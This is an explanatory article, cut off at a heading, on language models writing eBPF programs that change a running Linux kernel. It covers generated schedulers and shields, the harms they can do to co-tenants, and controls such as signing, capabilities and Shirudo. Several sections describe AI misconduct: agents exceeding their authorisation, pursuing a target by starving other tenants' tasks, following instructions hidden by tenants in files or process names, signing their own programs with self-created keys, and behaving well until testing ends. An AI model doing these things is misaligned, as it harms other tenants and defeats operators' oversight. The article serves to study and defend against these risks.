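# Letting language models change a running operating system: the risks of generated eBPF programs, and how verification and rollback contain them

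## How a running kernel is changed, and why language models are now asked to do it

A kernel is the core of an operating system. It runs with full privileges, controls the processors, memory, disks and network cards, and manages other programs' access to them. To open a file or send data, a program makes a system call, a request that the kernel carries out or refuses. The kernel also determines which program runs on which processor, and for how long. Linux, the kernel on most servers, does nearly all of this in one large body of tightly coupled code, so a fault in one part can crash the whole machine.

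The users, customers and services that share a machine, called its tenants, often share its kernel too. Many of them run in containers, which look like separate machines from the inside. Container tools such as Docker rely on Linux namespaces, each of which partitions one kind of resource, according to a Cloudflare article on kernel security. A namespace gives a tenant a private view of the network or the file system, but all the containers still use the same kernel. A change to that kernel therefore reaches every tenant at once, whoever asked for it. Virtual machines have their own kernels, though a host kernel usually still divides the hardware among them.

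eBPF is a Linux technology for making such changes while the machine keeps running. The name once stood for "extended Berkeley Packet Filter" and now stands for nothing in particular. It lets a privileged user load a small program into the kernel, which then executes that program whenever a chosen event occurs. Language models have begun to write these programs, which raises the question of what protects the tenants when a model gets one wrong.

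### The older ways to change a kernel

The mildest way to change a running kernel is to adjust its settings. Linux has many, but *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (Gbadamosi, Leonardi and colleagues, 2024) points out that they only tune existing policies. An administrator can use them to raise a limit or shorten an interval, but not to add a rule that the kernel's developers did not foresee.

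A kernel module allows much larger changes. It is compiled code that the kernel loads while running and executes with full kernel privileges, without proof that the code is safe. A bug in a module can crash a production server. The kernel's internal interfaces also change between releases, so a module's maintainers have to keep updating it.

Live patches are modules used only to replace individual functions in the running kernel. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Livepatch* page, the kernel redirects each call from the old function to the new one on entry. Some tasks (a task is a running program, or one thread of it) may be halfway through the old function when the patch is applied, so the kernel switches each task over when it is safe to do so. This usually takes a few seconds, but a single stuck task can delay it indefinitely. An administrator who forces the switch can no longer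 remove the patch module and should plan a reboot, which live patching is meant to avoid. Live patching is suitable for adding a missing bounds check, but poorly suited to trying out ten scheduling policies in an afternoon.

The remaining option is to install a new kernel and reboot. On each server, operators must stop the workloads, boot the machine, restart every service and test the result. Gbadamosi and colleagues say this takes weeks or months for a whole fleet. Getting a change into the official Linux source takes even longer. Several years can pass before the new kernel version is in common use, according to *eBPF Documentation*, the introduction on the eBPF project's website.

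### The life of an eBPF program

Gbadamosi and colleagues follow one small program from start to finish. Its job is to discard all incoming UDP packets that use version 4 of the internet protocol. (UDP is a simple way of sending data over a network; most look-ups of website names use it.)

An engineer writes the source code, typically in C. A compiler turns it into bytecode, a list of instructions for an abstract machine with eleven registers and a small, fixed-size stack. The kernel normally translates this bytecode for the computer's processor, so the same file can run on different kinds of computers. When the program runs, the kernel passes it one argument, a pointer to its context. Here the context describes a raw network packet, and the program has to compare the packet's start and end addresses before reading any of it, to avoid reading past the end.

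An ordinary program, the loader, then submits the bytecode through a system call named bpf. The kernel rejects the request if the loader lacks the necessary privileges. Otherwise the verifier, a part of the kernel, analyses the program before it is loaded and rejects it unless it can prove certain safety properties. Safety has a limited meaning here: according to eBPF Docs, a technical reference site, programs may not crash the kernel or break critical components. The verifier also rejects some harmless programs because it cannot analyse them.

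Once the program passes, a just-in-time compiler translates the bytecode into the machine's native instructions, so eBPF programs run about as fast as the kernel's own code. The kernel then gives the loader a file descriptor, a number that refers to the loaded program. The program is now in kernel memory but is not yet running.

An eBPF program takes effect when the loader attaches it to a hook, a point in the kernel where such a program can run. The UDP filter uses a hook in the network driver, ahead of the rest of the networking code. Other hooks sit at system calls, at security checks, or at the entry and exit of kernel functions. If none is suitable, an engineer can often place a probe almost anywhere in the kernel. Each eBPF program also has a type, which fixes where it may attach, what input it receives and which actions it may take. Some types can only observe, but the UDP filter's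 type can also block traffic. Once the filter is attached, the kernel runs it for every packet that arrives on that network interface, drops the UDP packets and passes the others on.

An eBPF program can call only the kernel functions allowed for its type, known as helpers, which do things like read the clock or rewrite a packet. Newer ones are called kfuncs, and many of these are not guaranteed to stay the same between kernel versions. A program keeps data between runs in maps, which are data stores such as arrays and hash tables that eBPF programs share with each other and with ordinary programs. For example, a filter could keep a list of blocked addresses in a map, so that an administrator could add to the list without changing the code.

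Each attachment has its own file descriptor, called a link. The kernel detaches the program when the last reference to the link closes, which normally happens when the loader exits or crashes. The loader can also pin the link by recording it in a special file system, and the program then stays attached after the loader is gone. None of these steps needs a reboot, so an engineer can load, withdraw and replace a program many times in an hour.

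### Replacing the scheduler

The scheduler is the part of the kernel that divides processor time among tasks. The Linux default is EEVDF (Earliest Eligible Virtual Deadline First), which is meant to give equal time to all runnable tasks of the same priority, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *EEVDF Scheduler* page. It tracks each task's lag, which is the processor time the task was due minus the time it received. If two tasks of the same priority share one processor for 100 milliseconds, each is due 50. If one gets 60 and the other 40, the first has a lag of −10 and the second a lag of +10. EEVDF considers only tasks whose lag is zero or more, calculates a virtual deadline for each, and runs the one with the earliest deadline. Tasks with short time slices get earlier deadlines, which helps programs that must respond quickly.

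sched_ext, part of Linux since version 6.12, lets an eBPF program do this job instead. The author fills in a set of callbacks, functions that the kernel calls at fixed moments in the life of a task. The Linux kernel documentation's *Extensible Scheduler Class* page describes what happens when a sleeping task wakes:

- The kernel calls select_cpu, which proposes a processor for the task and wakes that processor if it is idle. The proposal is only a hint, and the kernel ignores an impossible one.
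- It then calls enqueue, which puts the task in a queue. This can be the local queue of one processor, a global queue, or a queue that the scheduler's author has created. If select_cpu has already put the task in a local queue, the kernel skips this call.
- When a processor needs work, it looks in its own local queue, then in the global one. If both are empty, the kernel calls dispatch, which can move tasks from the author's queues into the local queue.

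All callbacks are optional, and a minimal scheduler that serves tasks in order of arrival needs only a few lines. A task in one of the author's own queues normally runs only if the scheduler's code moves it out of that queue. If the code keeps serving other queues first, the task starves, meaning that it is ready to run but gets little or no processor time. The scheduler handles all ordinary tasks on the machine, whichever tenant they belong to, unless the author sets a flag that restricts it to tasks that have opted in. If the kernel detects an internal error or a stalled task, or if an administrator stops the scheduler, the kernel returns every task to EEVDF.

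### Why the code now comes from language models

Two uses of generated eBPF programs recur. A generated scheduler is a sched_ext scheduler that a model writes for one particular workload, to try to outperform EEVDF on it. The research systems SchedCP and MorphSched both produce such schedulers. A generated shield is a program that blocks one vulnerable code path until the real patch is installed. Shirudo, a project by the eBPF developers Daniel Borkmann and John Fastabend, is built for shields that an agent writes. An agent is a language model that runs commands and tools in a loop to reach a goal.

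The main argument for having language models write schedulers is that few people can. *MorphSched* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports that 14 existing sched_ext schedulers contain 71,278 lines of code in total, about half of it eBPF code and half Rust code that loads and controls it. The largest scheduler has more than 16,000 lines. The two halves must define every shared name and data structure in the same way, and the eBPF code must also pass the verifier. The people who know a workload best, such as the operators of a web service, rarely have the skills to write such code.

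Workloads also vary too much for one general policy to suit them all. *Towards Agentic OS* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested batches of 40 parallel jobs in which 39 were short and one was long. Starting the long job first makes sense, since it may otherwise still be running alone after the rest have finished, but EEVDF cannot identify that job in advance. A language model may be able to identify it from the program and its build files. Earlier machine-learning schedulers mostly adjusted settings that engineers had chosen, and needed retraining for each kind of workload.

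Language models did not reliably save effort in 2025. Zheng and colleagues asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to write a plain first-come-first-served scheduler, starting from an empty folder. One of three attempts succeeded. It took 33 minutes and cost about $6, while they estimated that an expert would need five minutes. On some workloads, the resulting scheduler ran slower than EEVDF. Three attempts are very few, and models have improved a good deal since, but the comparison suggests that models are useful more because experts are scarce than because models outperform them.

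The argument for shields is speed. Borkmann and Fastabend (2026) write in *shirudo*, an abstract for the October 2026 Linux Plumbers Conference, that security fixes must now reach production machines at once, while data centres and embedded devices still go through long cycles of patching and rebooting. They tie the urgency to models such as Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, presumably because such models also help attackers find and exploit flaws. The abstract offers no measurements, but a case from the same year supports the point about reboots. On April 29, 2026, researchers disclosed a flaw that let a local user of a Linux machine gain higher privileges, according to *How Cloudflare responded to the “Copy Fail” Linux vulnerability* (Arges, Zaman and Islam, 2026). Cloudflare's reboot cycle takes four weeks, and according to sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare bpf-lsm*, a second-hand account, the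 company used an eBPF program to block the operation that the attack needed. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-31431 Mitigation for Managed OpenShift (Zero-Reboot BPF LSM DaemonSet)* offered customers a similar stopgap while the company prepared its fix. This is good evidence that operators want shields, but it doesn't show whether a model can write a sound one.

Cloudflare's engineers built an earlier shield against attackers who had used a system call named unshare to obtain administrator powers through a feature called user namespaces. They attached an eBPF program to a security hook that the kernel reaches just before it creates such a namespace. The program refuses any unshare request for a user namespace from someone without administrator rights. The check fits on a page, and most of the work was reading kernel code to find the right hook. Sometimes no suitable hook exists. According to LinuxBot's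 repost of LWN's *Shielding running kernels against exploits with BPF*, Fastabend's technique will not be fully effective until the kernel gains more hooks.

The model normally writes the code in advance and does not run inside the kernel. A scheduler makes a decision every time a task wakes, which is far too often to wait for a model's answer. The kernel executes an ordinary compiled program, which behaves the same whether a person or a model wrote it. People and tools can therefore examine and test the program before it goes live, but a mistake in the code repeats at every event until someone removes the program.

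### What "safe" leaves open

The verifier protects the kernel, but a program that passes it can still harm tenants. *eBPF Documentation* describes the verifier as a safety tool and "not a security tool inspecting what the programs are doing". The verifier accepts the UDP filter because the filter stays within its memory and always finishes, but on a shared server the filter would cut off most name look-ups for every tenant behind that network interface. Cloudflare's shield, likewise, would refuse unprivileged user namespaces both to an attacker and to a tenant with a legitimate use for them, and the tenant would see only the misleading message "Cannot allocate memory".

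The harm from a scheduler can be harder to see. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model with a single target, such as faster responses from one service, may reach it by starving background tasks. According to the Linux kernel documentation, sched_ext maintains system integrity "no matter what the BPF scheduler does". The kernel does step in when a task gets no processor time at all, treating the stall as an error and restoring EEVDF. But if a task gets just enough time to avoid counting as stalled, the kernel reports no error and leaves the scheduler running, even though the owner's machine is slow.

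## How a generated kernel program can harm other users of the machine

A program that passes the verifier can still take processor time from other tenants, slow down operations that everyone uses, refuse legitimate requests, or break other users' eBPF programs. It may also leak data, and it can cause a crash if the kernel has a bug.

Most of the evidence comes from programs that people wrote. No publicly known production incident appears to involve a kernel program written by a model, but this is weak reassurance, since few such programs have reached production. Cruzado's *Cisco and OpenAI Launch Shirudo for Linux Runtime Security* reports that Shirudo was still a pre-release project when the two companies launched it on November 23, 2026. Zhang and colleagues write that their generated schedulers would need stronger analysis, longer stress tests and further guardrails before production use.

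### Starving other tenants' tasks

When a scheduler favours one queue, the loss to everyone else depends on how busy that queue is. Suppose a web service and another tenant's batch job share one processor. The batch job needs an hour of processor time, and the web service has enough requests to keep the processor busy 95% of the time. If each has one task of equal priority, EEVDF gives each about half the processor. The batch job finishes in two hours, and the web service falls behind.

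The web service's owner then asks a model for a scheduler that makes the service faster, and the model writes one that always serves the web service's queue first. The batch job now gets only the 5% of processor time that the web service leaves unused, so the job takes 20 hours instead of two. If the web service gets busier and needs the whole processor, the batch job gets no time at all.

With 5% of CPU time, the batch job still runs for about 50 milliseconds of every second, too much for the kernel to count it as stalled. The other tenant gets no explanation for the slow machine, and the web service's owner sees only faster responses and an empty error log.

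Starvation can also spread beyond the two competing programs. Zhang and colleagues warn that an aggressive scheduler may delay system workers (background tasks the rest of the machine depends on) or push unrelated tasks into a low-priority queue. They add that this could eventually stall the whole system.

Operators can limit the damage by restricting the scheduler to tasks that have opted in. According to the Linux kernel documentation, EEVDF then still schedules all the ordinary tasks, which take precedence over the opted-in ones. A bad scheduler therefore mostly hurts the people who chose to use it. But an opted-in service has to wait behind everyone else's ordinary tasks, so this mode is a poor way to speed up one service on a busy machine.

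### Adding delay at a busy hook

An eBPF program adds its running time to every event that reaches its hook. If a program takes 2 microseconds to run and its hook fires 500,000 times a second, the program uses 500,000 × 2 = 1,000,000 microseconds of processor time every second, which fully occupies one processor core.

On a 64-core server, one core is less than 2% of capacity, so an operator might not notice the loss. But the lost time comes from the tasks that trigger the hook, and some lose much more than others. A thread that makes one system call every 10 microseconds makes 100,000 a second. If the program adds 2 microseconds to each call, the thread makes only about 83,000 a second, and its owner loses a sixth of the throughput without having changed anything.

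The monitoring company Datadog has seen this in practice with Workload Protection, a security product that uses eBPF to watch for attacks on customers' machines. Fournier describes five years of running it in *Hardening eBPF for runtime security*. He reports that some hooks, such as those that fire at every system call, can slow the acceptance of new network connections and consume the host's resources. He gives no figures for the delay but says it can force customers to add servers to handle the same traffic.

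How much a program slows the machine depends on choices that look minor in the source code. A hook on a function in an ordinary program is usually slower than one on a kernel function because it needs two extra switches between the program and the kernel. Some maps are slow because the processors have to coordinate access to them; others avoid this by giving each processor its own copy of the data. Fournier finds that the program's complexity is often the main source of overhead. The verifier's size limit gives little protection, since it rose from 4,096 instructions in early versions to one million in kernel 5.2, and a program that is certain to finish can still be far too slow for a busy hook.

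Memory can also run short. Some maps allocate memory only as they need it, so their size depends on what the machine's tenants do. If these maps grow under strict memory limits, the kernel may kill processes. Maps with a fixed size avoid this problem but can fill up. Fournier describes a program that adds an entry when a connection attempt begins and removes it when the attempt ends. An attacker can start many attempts that never end, until the map is full. He worries that a security tool would then miss new activity. A shield built the same way would have to either allow or refuse the connections it couldn't record, and if it refused them, one tenant could cut off all the others.

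### Refusing legitimate operations and packets

A shield is meant to block something, so its most likely failure is blocking too much. Fournier lists several pitfalls in writing rules that detect attacks, and most of them also apply to writing a shield.

The kernel identifies each system call by a number, but 32-bit and 64-bit programs on the same machine can use different numbers for the same call. On x86 processors, for instance, call 11 starts a new program in 32-bit code and releases memory in 64-bit code. A shield that doesn't account for this may block a harmless call in one kind of program and miss the dangerous call in the other.

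Process numbers cause similar trouble, because Linux reuses them. Suppose a shield keeps a record of each process under its number, and misses one process ending and another taking its number. The new process then inherits the old one's record. If the shield had marked the old process as suspicious, it would refuse requests from the new one, even if the new one is innocent. Fournier says missed events become more likely when the machine is under heavy load, so the fault may never appear on a lightly loaded test machine.

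He considers faulty rules especially dangerous when they kill processes or block access to important resources. He compares the risk with the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which the security company's faulty update crashed Windows machines around the world. eBPF might have prevented that particular fault, he writes, but could cause a similar incident in many other ways. For example, a rule that blocked the wrong system call on every server in a fleet could cause an outage without crashing any kernel. Cruzado advises Shirudo operators to check whether a shield would block legitimate requests and whether removing it restores normal service.

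### Conflicts with other people's eBPF programs

A server may already run eBPF programs from several vendors when a generated one is loaded, and some of them may attach to the same place. On a network interface, for example, programs called traffic control classifiers form a chain. Each can inspect or change a packet, so the packets that reach a later program depend on what the earlier ones did. OpenTelemetry's *OBI and Cilium compatibility* describes a chain that includes OBI, a monitoring tool that does not modify packets, and Cilium, which provides networking for containers and changes how packets flow.

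In 2022, a conflict of this kind between Datadog's product and Cilium cut off containers in production. Both products attached classifiers to the network interfaces of pods, which are groups of containers managed by the Kubernetes system. Each classifier has a priority, which determines its place in the chain, and a handle, which identifies it. Cilium always used priority 1 and handle 0:1. Fournier gives this sequence of events:

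- Datadog's software sometimes loaded its classifiers before Cilium did, and received handle 0:1.
- Cilium then loaded its own classifiers under the same handle, which replaced Datadog's.
- Datadog's software included a cleanup routine for resources left behind by network namespaces that were no longer in use. It misread the replacement as a signal to clean up, and deleted the classifiers that were now there. These were Cilium's.

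The affected pods lost some or all of their network connectivity until someone restarted them by hand. Fournier stresses that two products can each be correct and stable and still cause an outage together. Testing either one alone would probably have missed the fault, which appeared only when both were installed and loaded in a particular order.

Datadog changed its default priority to 10 so that networking software could run first. It also made the cleanup routine more cautious, agreed on conventions with vendors such as Cilium, and added warnings for when another program might interfere with its own. These fixes depend on every vendor knowing and following the conventions. In a conference talk the same year, Borkmann (2022) used a recent incident to argue for changing the kernel. His proposal gave each classifier a link, so that the kernel could track which program owned an attachment.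 Fournier counts links and the newer type of classifier among eBPF's later improvements, but many servers run older kernels. Datadog supports kernels back to version 4.15.

Shirudo deals with other eBPF programs more bluntly. When a host is enforcing Shirudo's controls, Cilium's eBPF networking will not start, and the security tools Tetragon and Falco cannot load their eBPF programs, according to Cruzado's account of the project's documentation. This prevents many conflicts, but an operator who installs Shirudo to block one attack may have to give up the tools that detect others, or replace the network software that the tenants rely on.

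#### Competition for the scheduler slot

The kernel used to allow only one sched_ext scheduler at a time. In 2024, a user who tried to load a second one got an error, which Righi (2024), in *scx_utils*, reworded to make clear that another scheduler was already running. One team's generated scheduler could therefore block another team's, even if their workloads were unrelated. Righi later fixed a worse problem in the kernel. If one scheduler was being removed while another was loading, the kernel could continue to act as if a scheduler was running after it had gone, and every later attempt to load one failed.

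Linux 7.3 can run several schedulers at once, a change Torvalds merged on August 20 (Torvalds and Heo, 2026, *History log of /linux/kernel/sched/ext/sub.c*). The change relies on cgroups, which are groups of tasks that Linux uses to share out resources. Container tools normally give each container its own cgroup. A root scheduler can now hand a cgroup, with any groups inside it, to a nested scheduler and grant that scheduler the use of certain processors. It can withdraw the grant at any time. A tenant's scheduler can therefore manage that tenant's tasks and leave other tenants' tasks alone.

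This arrangement can starve a task in a new way, because the task may be restricted to processors that its scheduler can't access. During development, such a task waited until the kernel declared a stall and removed the whole scheduler. Linux 7.3 can instead run these tasks itself, using a reserve that is 2% of each processor's time by default. If too many tasks need rescue, the kernel removes the nested scheduler that has recently used the most of this reserve. Heo's changes also stop a faulty scheduler from repeatedly putting the same task back in a queue, a loop that could take over a processor and block stall detection.

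Nested schedulers should make it safer for one tenant to try a generated scheduler. But a bad nested scheduler can still starve tasks within its own cgroup, and a bad root scheduler can give the nested ones too little CPU time. The code is also new, and Heo notes in the summary that a number of fixes arrived late in the development cycle.

### Why a generated program would do harm

A model can write the same harmful program by mistake, by pursuing its stated target at other people's expense, or by acting on hostile instructions or on aims of its own that nobody wanted. The cause matters because a defence against one cause may do little against another.

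#### Honest mistakes

People caused the Datadog outage by mistake. The best-documented case involving a model is the slow scheduler that Claude Code wrote for Zheng and colleagues. The two failed attempts in that trial did no harm because one produced only pseudo-code and the other produced a tool that traced the scheduler instead of replacing it. But the agent needed administrator rights and could have crashed the machine while testing.

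To prevent the Datadog outage, the program's author would have needed both skill and knowledge of what else was running on the machine, including which handle another vendor's software always uses. An agent with permission to inspect the host can look this up, but a model given only the source code of the program it is writing cannot.

#### Pursuing the target at others' expense

A model may also do exactly what someone asked for, with bad results for everyone else. Zhang and colleagues' warning about starved background tasks is an example. They give this risk as a reason for MorphSched's design but do not report how often such starvation happens. They tested MorphSched without its memory of earlier attempts but left the protection for background work in place, so how often an unprotected model would starve other tasks remains unknown.

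MorphSched's protection is a second target. Let T₀ be the amount of work that the background job completes per second under EEVDF, T the amount under the generated scheduler, and ρ the share that the job must keep. The shortfall is then

V = max(0, (ρT₀ − T) / T₀).

MorphSched accepts a scheduler only if this shortfall is zero and the foreground program meets its own target. One plan for the Redis data store set ρ at 85%, so a scheduler could cut the background job's throughput by up to 15% and still pass.

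In a test of Redis alongside a processor-heavy background job, the generated scheduler cut Redis's 99th-percentile response time from 14.1 to 10.9 milliseconds, while the background job kept 89.2% of its throughput. Across four foreground programs, the background job kept between 89.9% and 116.3% of its throughput on average, so in some cases it ran faster. These results are encouraging, but each test had only one foreground program and one background job. A shared server may have dozens of tenants, and the shortfall formula covers only the jobs that someone measures. Even an 11% loss may be unacceptable to a tenant who never agreed to it.

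#### Hostile instructions and unwanted aims

In 2026, AI companies disclosed several incidents in which their agents exceeded their authorisation. An agent that writes kernel programs could do the same with much greater power over the machine, whether following an attacker's instructions or pursuing an aim its developers had not intended.

An attacker may not need access to the agent. The agents built by Zheng and colleagues can read files and the names and commands of running processes to work out what a workload needs. On a shared machine, tenants control some of that text, and one of them could hide instructions in it. The scheduler that MorphSched generated for Redis gives priority to tasks named redis-server, so a tenant could also try to get that priority for another program by giving it the same name.

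In 2021, Fournier's team at Datadog built ebpfkit to demonstrate what a deliberately hostile eBPF program can do. It is a rootkit, which is software that hides an intruder's presence on a machine. Using only eBPF, it could hide processes, scan the network, send data out and receive commands. Kernel developers have since restricted some of the functions that make such attacks possible, but Fournier still considers unrestricted eBPF dangerous.

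Tests also catch hostile programs less reliably than mistaken ones. A test that closely resembles real use will often expose a mistake, but a hostile author can write a program that checks the clock or a value in an eBPF map and does no harm until the test is over.

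## Deciding what the model may change and who may load the result

A malicious program can behave well until testing ends, so operators also need limits that don't depend on testing. They can restrict what the model may change and prevent it from loading the programs it writes.

An operator can let a model adjust only the settings on a list, choose among existing schedulers, fill in a fixed template, or write arbitrary code. Each option lets the model solve more problems than the one before but gives a reviewer more to check.

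### Adjusting listed settings

LumOS, a project of Columbia University's DAPLab, gives a model very little authority. An agent reads performance counters from a running machine and proposes new values for scheduler settings (DAPLab, *LumOS*, 2025). The researchers tested it on CFS, the default Linux scheduler before EEVDF. The settings include the shortest time a task normally runs before another can replace it and the period in which every waiting task should get a turn.

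The agent can act only through typed tools, functions that accept only certain kinds of input. Software outside the model checks each value's units and range, and whether the values are consistent with each other. Suppose the agent sends 3 to set a minimum run time of 3 milliseconds. The setting is in nanoseconds, so the correct value is 3,000,000, and a range check can reject the 3. Another check could reject a minimum run time longer than the period in which every task should get a turn.

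LumOS applies an accepted value provisionally, measures the effect, and then either commits the change or reverts to the old value. Operators can require approval for some changes, and LumOS keeps a log of what the agent did.

In DAPLab's own tests, LumOS achieved a 99th-percentile response time (the time within which 99% of requests finish) about 3% lower than a kernel expert did. It beat two conventional automatic tuners by 5.0% and 7.1%. These gains are small, and a single expert is a weak benchmark.

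An optional second model makes quick, temporary adjustments while the main one is still working. During recovery from a disturbance, the 95th-percentile response time was about 38 milliseconds with both models, 54 with the main model alone and 103 without tuning. The pair settled in 10 to 15 seconds instead of about 200. But the faster model can act every second, too often for a person to approve each change, so the limits have to be tight enough that every permitted value is tolerable.

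A permitted value can still harm some workloads. Longer uninterrupted runs, for example, suit batch jobs but make interactive programs wait. The scheduler's fairness rules still apply, however, so a bad setting is much less likely to starve a tenant than a bad scheduler is. But the agent can't add a rule that the scheduler lacks, such as starting the long job first in Zheng and colleagues' test.

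### Choosing a scheduler or filling in a template

An agent that can choose among existing sched_ext schedulers can make much larger changes, because each scheduler has its own rules for queues and processors. The agent still writes no code, and operators can test every scheduler on their list on the real workload before the agent chooses one.

The main risk is a scheduler that doesn't suit the workload. One that favours interactive programs may work well on a desktop computer and badly on a server full of batch jobs. Existing schedulers can also have faults, and an operator who puts one of the larger ones on the list is trusting a lot of code that few people have read closely.

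With a template, such as the one in MorphSched, engineers write most of the program once and leave a few gaps for the model to fill. One gap might be the rule that assigns each task to a queue. The engineers can put protections in the fixed part. For instance, if the fixed code serves the background queue every 20 milliseconds, the model can't remove that guarantee, but it could still put so many tasks in the queue that each one waits a long time. A template also limits the model to the kinds of policy the engineers had in mind.

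### Writing free code

A model that writes free-form code can do anything the program's type, its hook and the verifier allow. Shirudo's developers chose this option, and Borkmann and Fastabend write that Shirudo has no configuration language of its own because "agents work far better with code directly".

They offer no measurements, but the claim is plausible. Models have presumably seen far more C code than examples of any new configuration language. Such a language also covers only the cases its designers foresaw, but each vulnerability may need a different check. One shield might have to inspect a system call's arguments, and another a packet's length.

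Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher at Expel, sees great potential in eBPF for blocking attacks but questions whether agents should write rules that affect the kernel, according to TecnoAndroid's *Shirudo, il tool open source di OpenAI e Cisco che protegge Linux*.

Borkmann and Fastabend base their argument on how well the agent writes, but free-form code also makes much more work for the reviewer. A reviewer can check a proposed setting against a list of permitted values in seconds. To approve a new program, the reviewer has to work out what it does in every situation, including untested ones. A restricted language could therefore be worthwhile even if agents wrote it less well.

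Operators can also restrict free code by program type. If they accept only programs for security hooks, for instance, they rule out generated schedulers and packet filters. This seems a sensible compromise for shields, which often need a check that no existing setting provides. For schedulers, operators can try the settings and existing schedulers first.

### The right to load a program

Linux divides the powers of root, the administrator account, into capabilities that a process can hold separately. To load an eBPF program, a process generally needs CAP_BPF plus any other capabilities that the program's type requires, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *BPF signing* page. Network programs usually also need CAP_NET_ADMIN, and tracing programs need CAP_PERFMON. An agent with these capabilities has less power than root, but it can still, for example, load a tracing program that reads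 kernel memory, which may contain other tenants' data.

A setting named kernel.unprivileged_bpf_disabled determines whether users without such capabilities can load anything. If it is 0, they can load a few simple types of program, such as filters on their own network connections. If it is 1 or 2, they can't load any. An administrator can change a 2 at any time, but a 1 stays until the machine reboots. Many Linux distributions turn unprivileged loading off by default, partly because a bug in the verifier could let an ordinary user take over the machine.

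Since version 6.9, Linux has also let administrators delegate part of this power with a BPF token. The administrator sets up a special file system and lists the commands, map types, program types and attachment types that the file system will allow. A process in a container can then obtain a token from that file system and load the allowed types of program without holding the capabilities for the whole machine.

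The token restricts the kind of program but not what the program does. A container with a token for network filters can load a filter that blocks one attacker or a filter that drops every packet. Tokens are therefore better suited to a trusted loading service than to an agent whose code nobody has checked.

### Why the agent should hold neither root nor the signing key

An agent can write a kernel program without permission to load it in production. It needs to load programs while experimenting, which is why Claude Code had administrator rights in Zheng and colleagues' trial. An operator can grant those rights inside a disposable virtual machine, but a container would not be enough because it shares the host's kernel. Once someone has approved the program, a small service outside the agent's control can load it on the production machine.

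If the agent had root in production, it could bypass most of the other defences. It could load an unreviewed program, turn off monitoring, or detach someone else's program, as Datadog's cleanup routine did to Cilium's. A tenant who tricked the agent with instructions hidden in a file would gain the same powers.

A valid signature is evidence that a person approved the program if only a human reviewer can use the signing key. When the agent can use the key too, the signature shows only that the program came from the agent or from someone who misled it. The key doesn't have to belong to a person, though. SchedCP, for example, issues a deployment token only after a generated scheduler passes its checks.

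### Signing a program that changes as it loads

A digital signature applies to an exact sequence of bytes. A developer creates it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If a single byte changes, the check fails.

eBPF programs are awkward to sign because their bytes change between the developer's computer and the kernel. The Linux kernel documentation gives four reasons:

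- A program refers to each of its maps by a file descriptor, which the kernel assigns at load time, so it differs from one run to the next.
- Kernel data structures vary between versions. If a field is 40 bytes from the start of a structure on one kernel and 48 on another, the loading software has to correct the program to match.
- The loading software must replace the names of kernel functions and variables with identifiers or addresses from the running kernel.
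- It also has to create maps for the program's global variables and fill in their starting values.

A developer can't make these changes in advance without knowing the exact machine. The solution is to sign a small eBPF program, the signed loader, that makes them on the target machine. The signed loader's own instructions are the same everywhere. The real program travels with it as data, in what is called the metadata map, along with a list of the corrections to make. The signature covers

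I ‖ D,

where I is the signed loader's instructions, D is the contents of the metadata map, and ‖ means that one follows the other. Loading then takes five steps:

1. An ordinary program creates the metadata map and marks it as exclusive to the signed loader, which it identifies by a hash (a short fingerprint calculated from the loader's bytes). It fills the map and freezes it, so that no ordinary program can change the contents.
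2. It submits the signed loader to the kernel, along with the signature and the name of a keyring, which is a collection of trusted public keys.
3. The kernel joins the instructions to the frozen data and checks the signature over both. If the check fails, the load stops.
4. The verifier analyses the signed loader like any other eBPF program.
5. The signed loader runs, creates the maps, makes the corrections and loads the real program, which must also pass the verifier.

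The kernel began checking the data itself (step 3) in 2026. BestHub's *Understanding the BPF Loader and Its Signature Schemes* outlines the earlier scheme, in which the signed loader compared the data with a known hash when it ran. A security policy that had to accept or refuse the loader before it ran therefore relied on the loader to make this comparison later.

The developers responsible for kernel security modules and integrity checks had raised this question with the eBPF developers. Borkmann (2026) set out the new rule in a July patch, *Documentation/bpf*. The kernel checks both the instructions and the data before it applies a policy to the load, so the load is never half-verified at that point. The kernel also uses the same map it checked, so an attacker can't swap in another one afterwards.

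According to the Linux kernel documentation, a valid signature establishes "origin and integrity, not safety". If an authorised person signs a scheduler that starves background tasks, the signature will still be valid on every machine. A signature also covers the data only as it was at load time. If a signed shield reads its list of blocked addresses from an ordinary map, anyone who can write to that map can change what the shield blocks without a new signature.

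### Making the kernel insist on a signature

The kernel records whether a program has a valid signature but still loads unsigned programs. To refuse them, an operator needs a Linux Security Module (LSM), a component that can block sensitive operations. An eBPF program can enforce the signing policy when attached to an LSM hook, the same kind of hook that Cloudflare used for its shield.

The policy also has to specify whose signatures count. A process can ask the kernel to check a signature against the process's own session keyring, so an agent could create a key, add it to that keyring and sign its own program. The kernel would then record the signature as verified. The sample policy in the Linux kernel documentation prevents this by accepting keys from users' keyrings only if the keys are on an approved list.

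That policy also logs every decision, including refusals. But the kernel rejects any attempt to load a program with an invalid signature before the policy runs, so the log omits those attempts. An operator who wants to know whether someone is trying forged signatures would need another way to record them.

Hornet is a separate security module that checks the signature on a program and can also compare hashes of up to 64 maps with hashes in the signature, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Hornet* page. If the signature is valid but includes no map hashes, Hornet gives an intermediate result, and another security module has to decide whether to allow the program.

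Hornet also doesn't guarantee that each map ends up in the position the developer intended, because it checks only that the program uses maps with the right contents. It doesn't protect against theft of the signing key or attacks after loading. The newer built-in check gives a policy's author fewer cases to handle, since a signed program has either passed completely or failed to load.

### Shirudo

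Shirudo is still a pre-release project, but it is the most developed public attempt to combine generated code with these controls. Engineers at Isovalent, which Cisco owns, developed it as a rewrite of Tetragon, their earlier security tool, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Cisco Release Open-Source Tool to Shield Unpatched Linux Systems*.

*Shirudo* (Bisi, 2026) describes how a shield gets from the operator's computer to the target machine. A person or an agent writes the shield, and the operator signs it and publishes it in a registry, a server like those that store container images. The target machine fetches the package and verifies it before loading the shield. The machine then records the event with its Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip. Later, the operator can compare the TPM's signed evidence with the shields that were supposed to be running.

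Shirudo is stricter than standard Linux about who can load eBPF programs. Once the machine has started, the kernel accepts them from ordinary software only through loaders signed with the operator's key. This applies even to root, according to Cybersecurity360's *Shirudo di OpenAI e Cisco*, an article based on the project's documentation. An agent that gained root on the target machine would still need a valid signature to load a new shield.

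#### Who approves a shield

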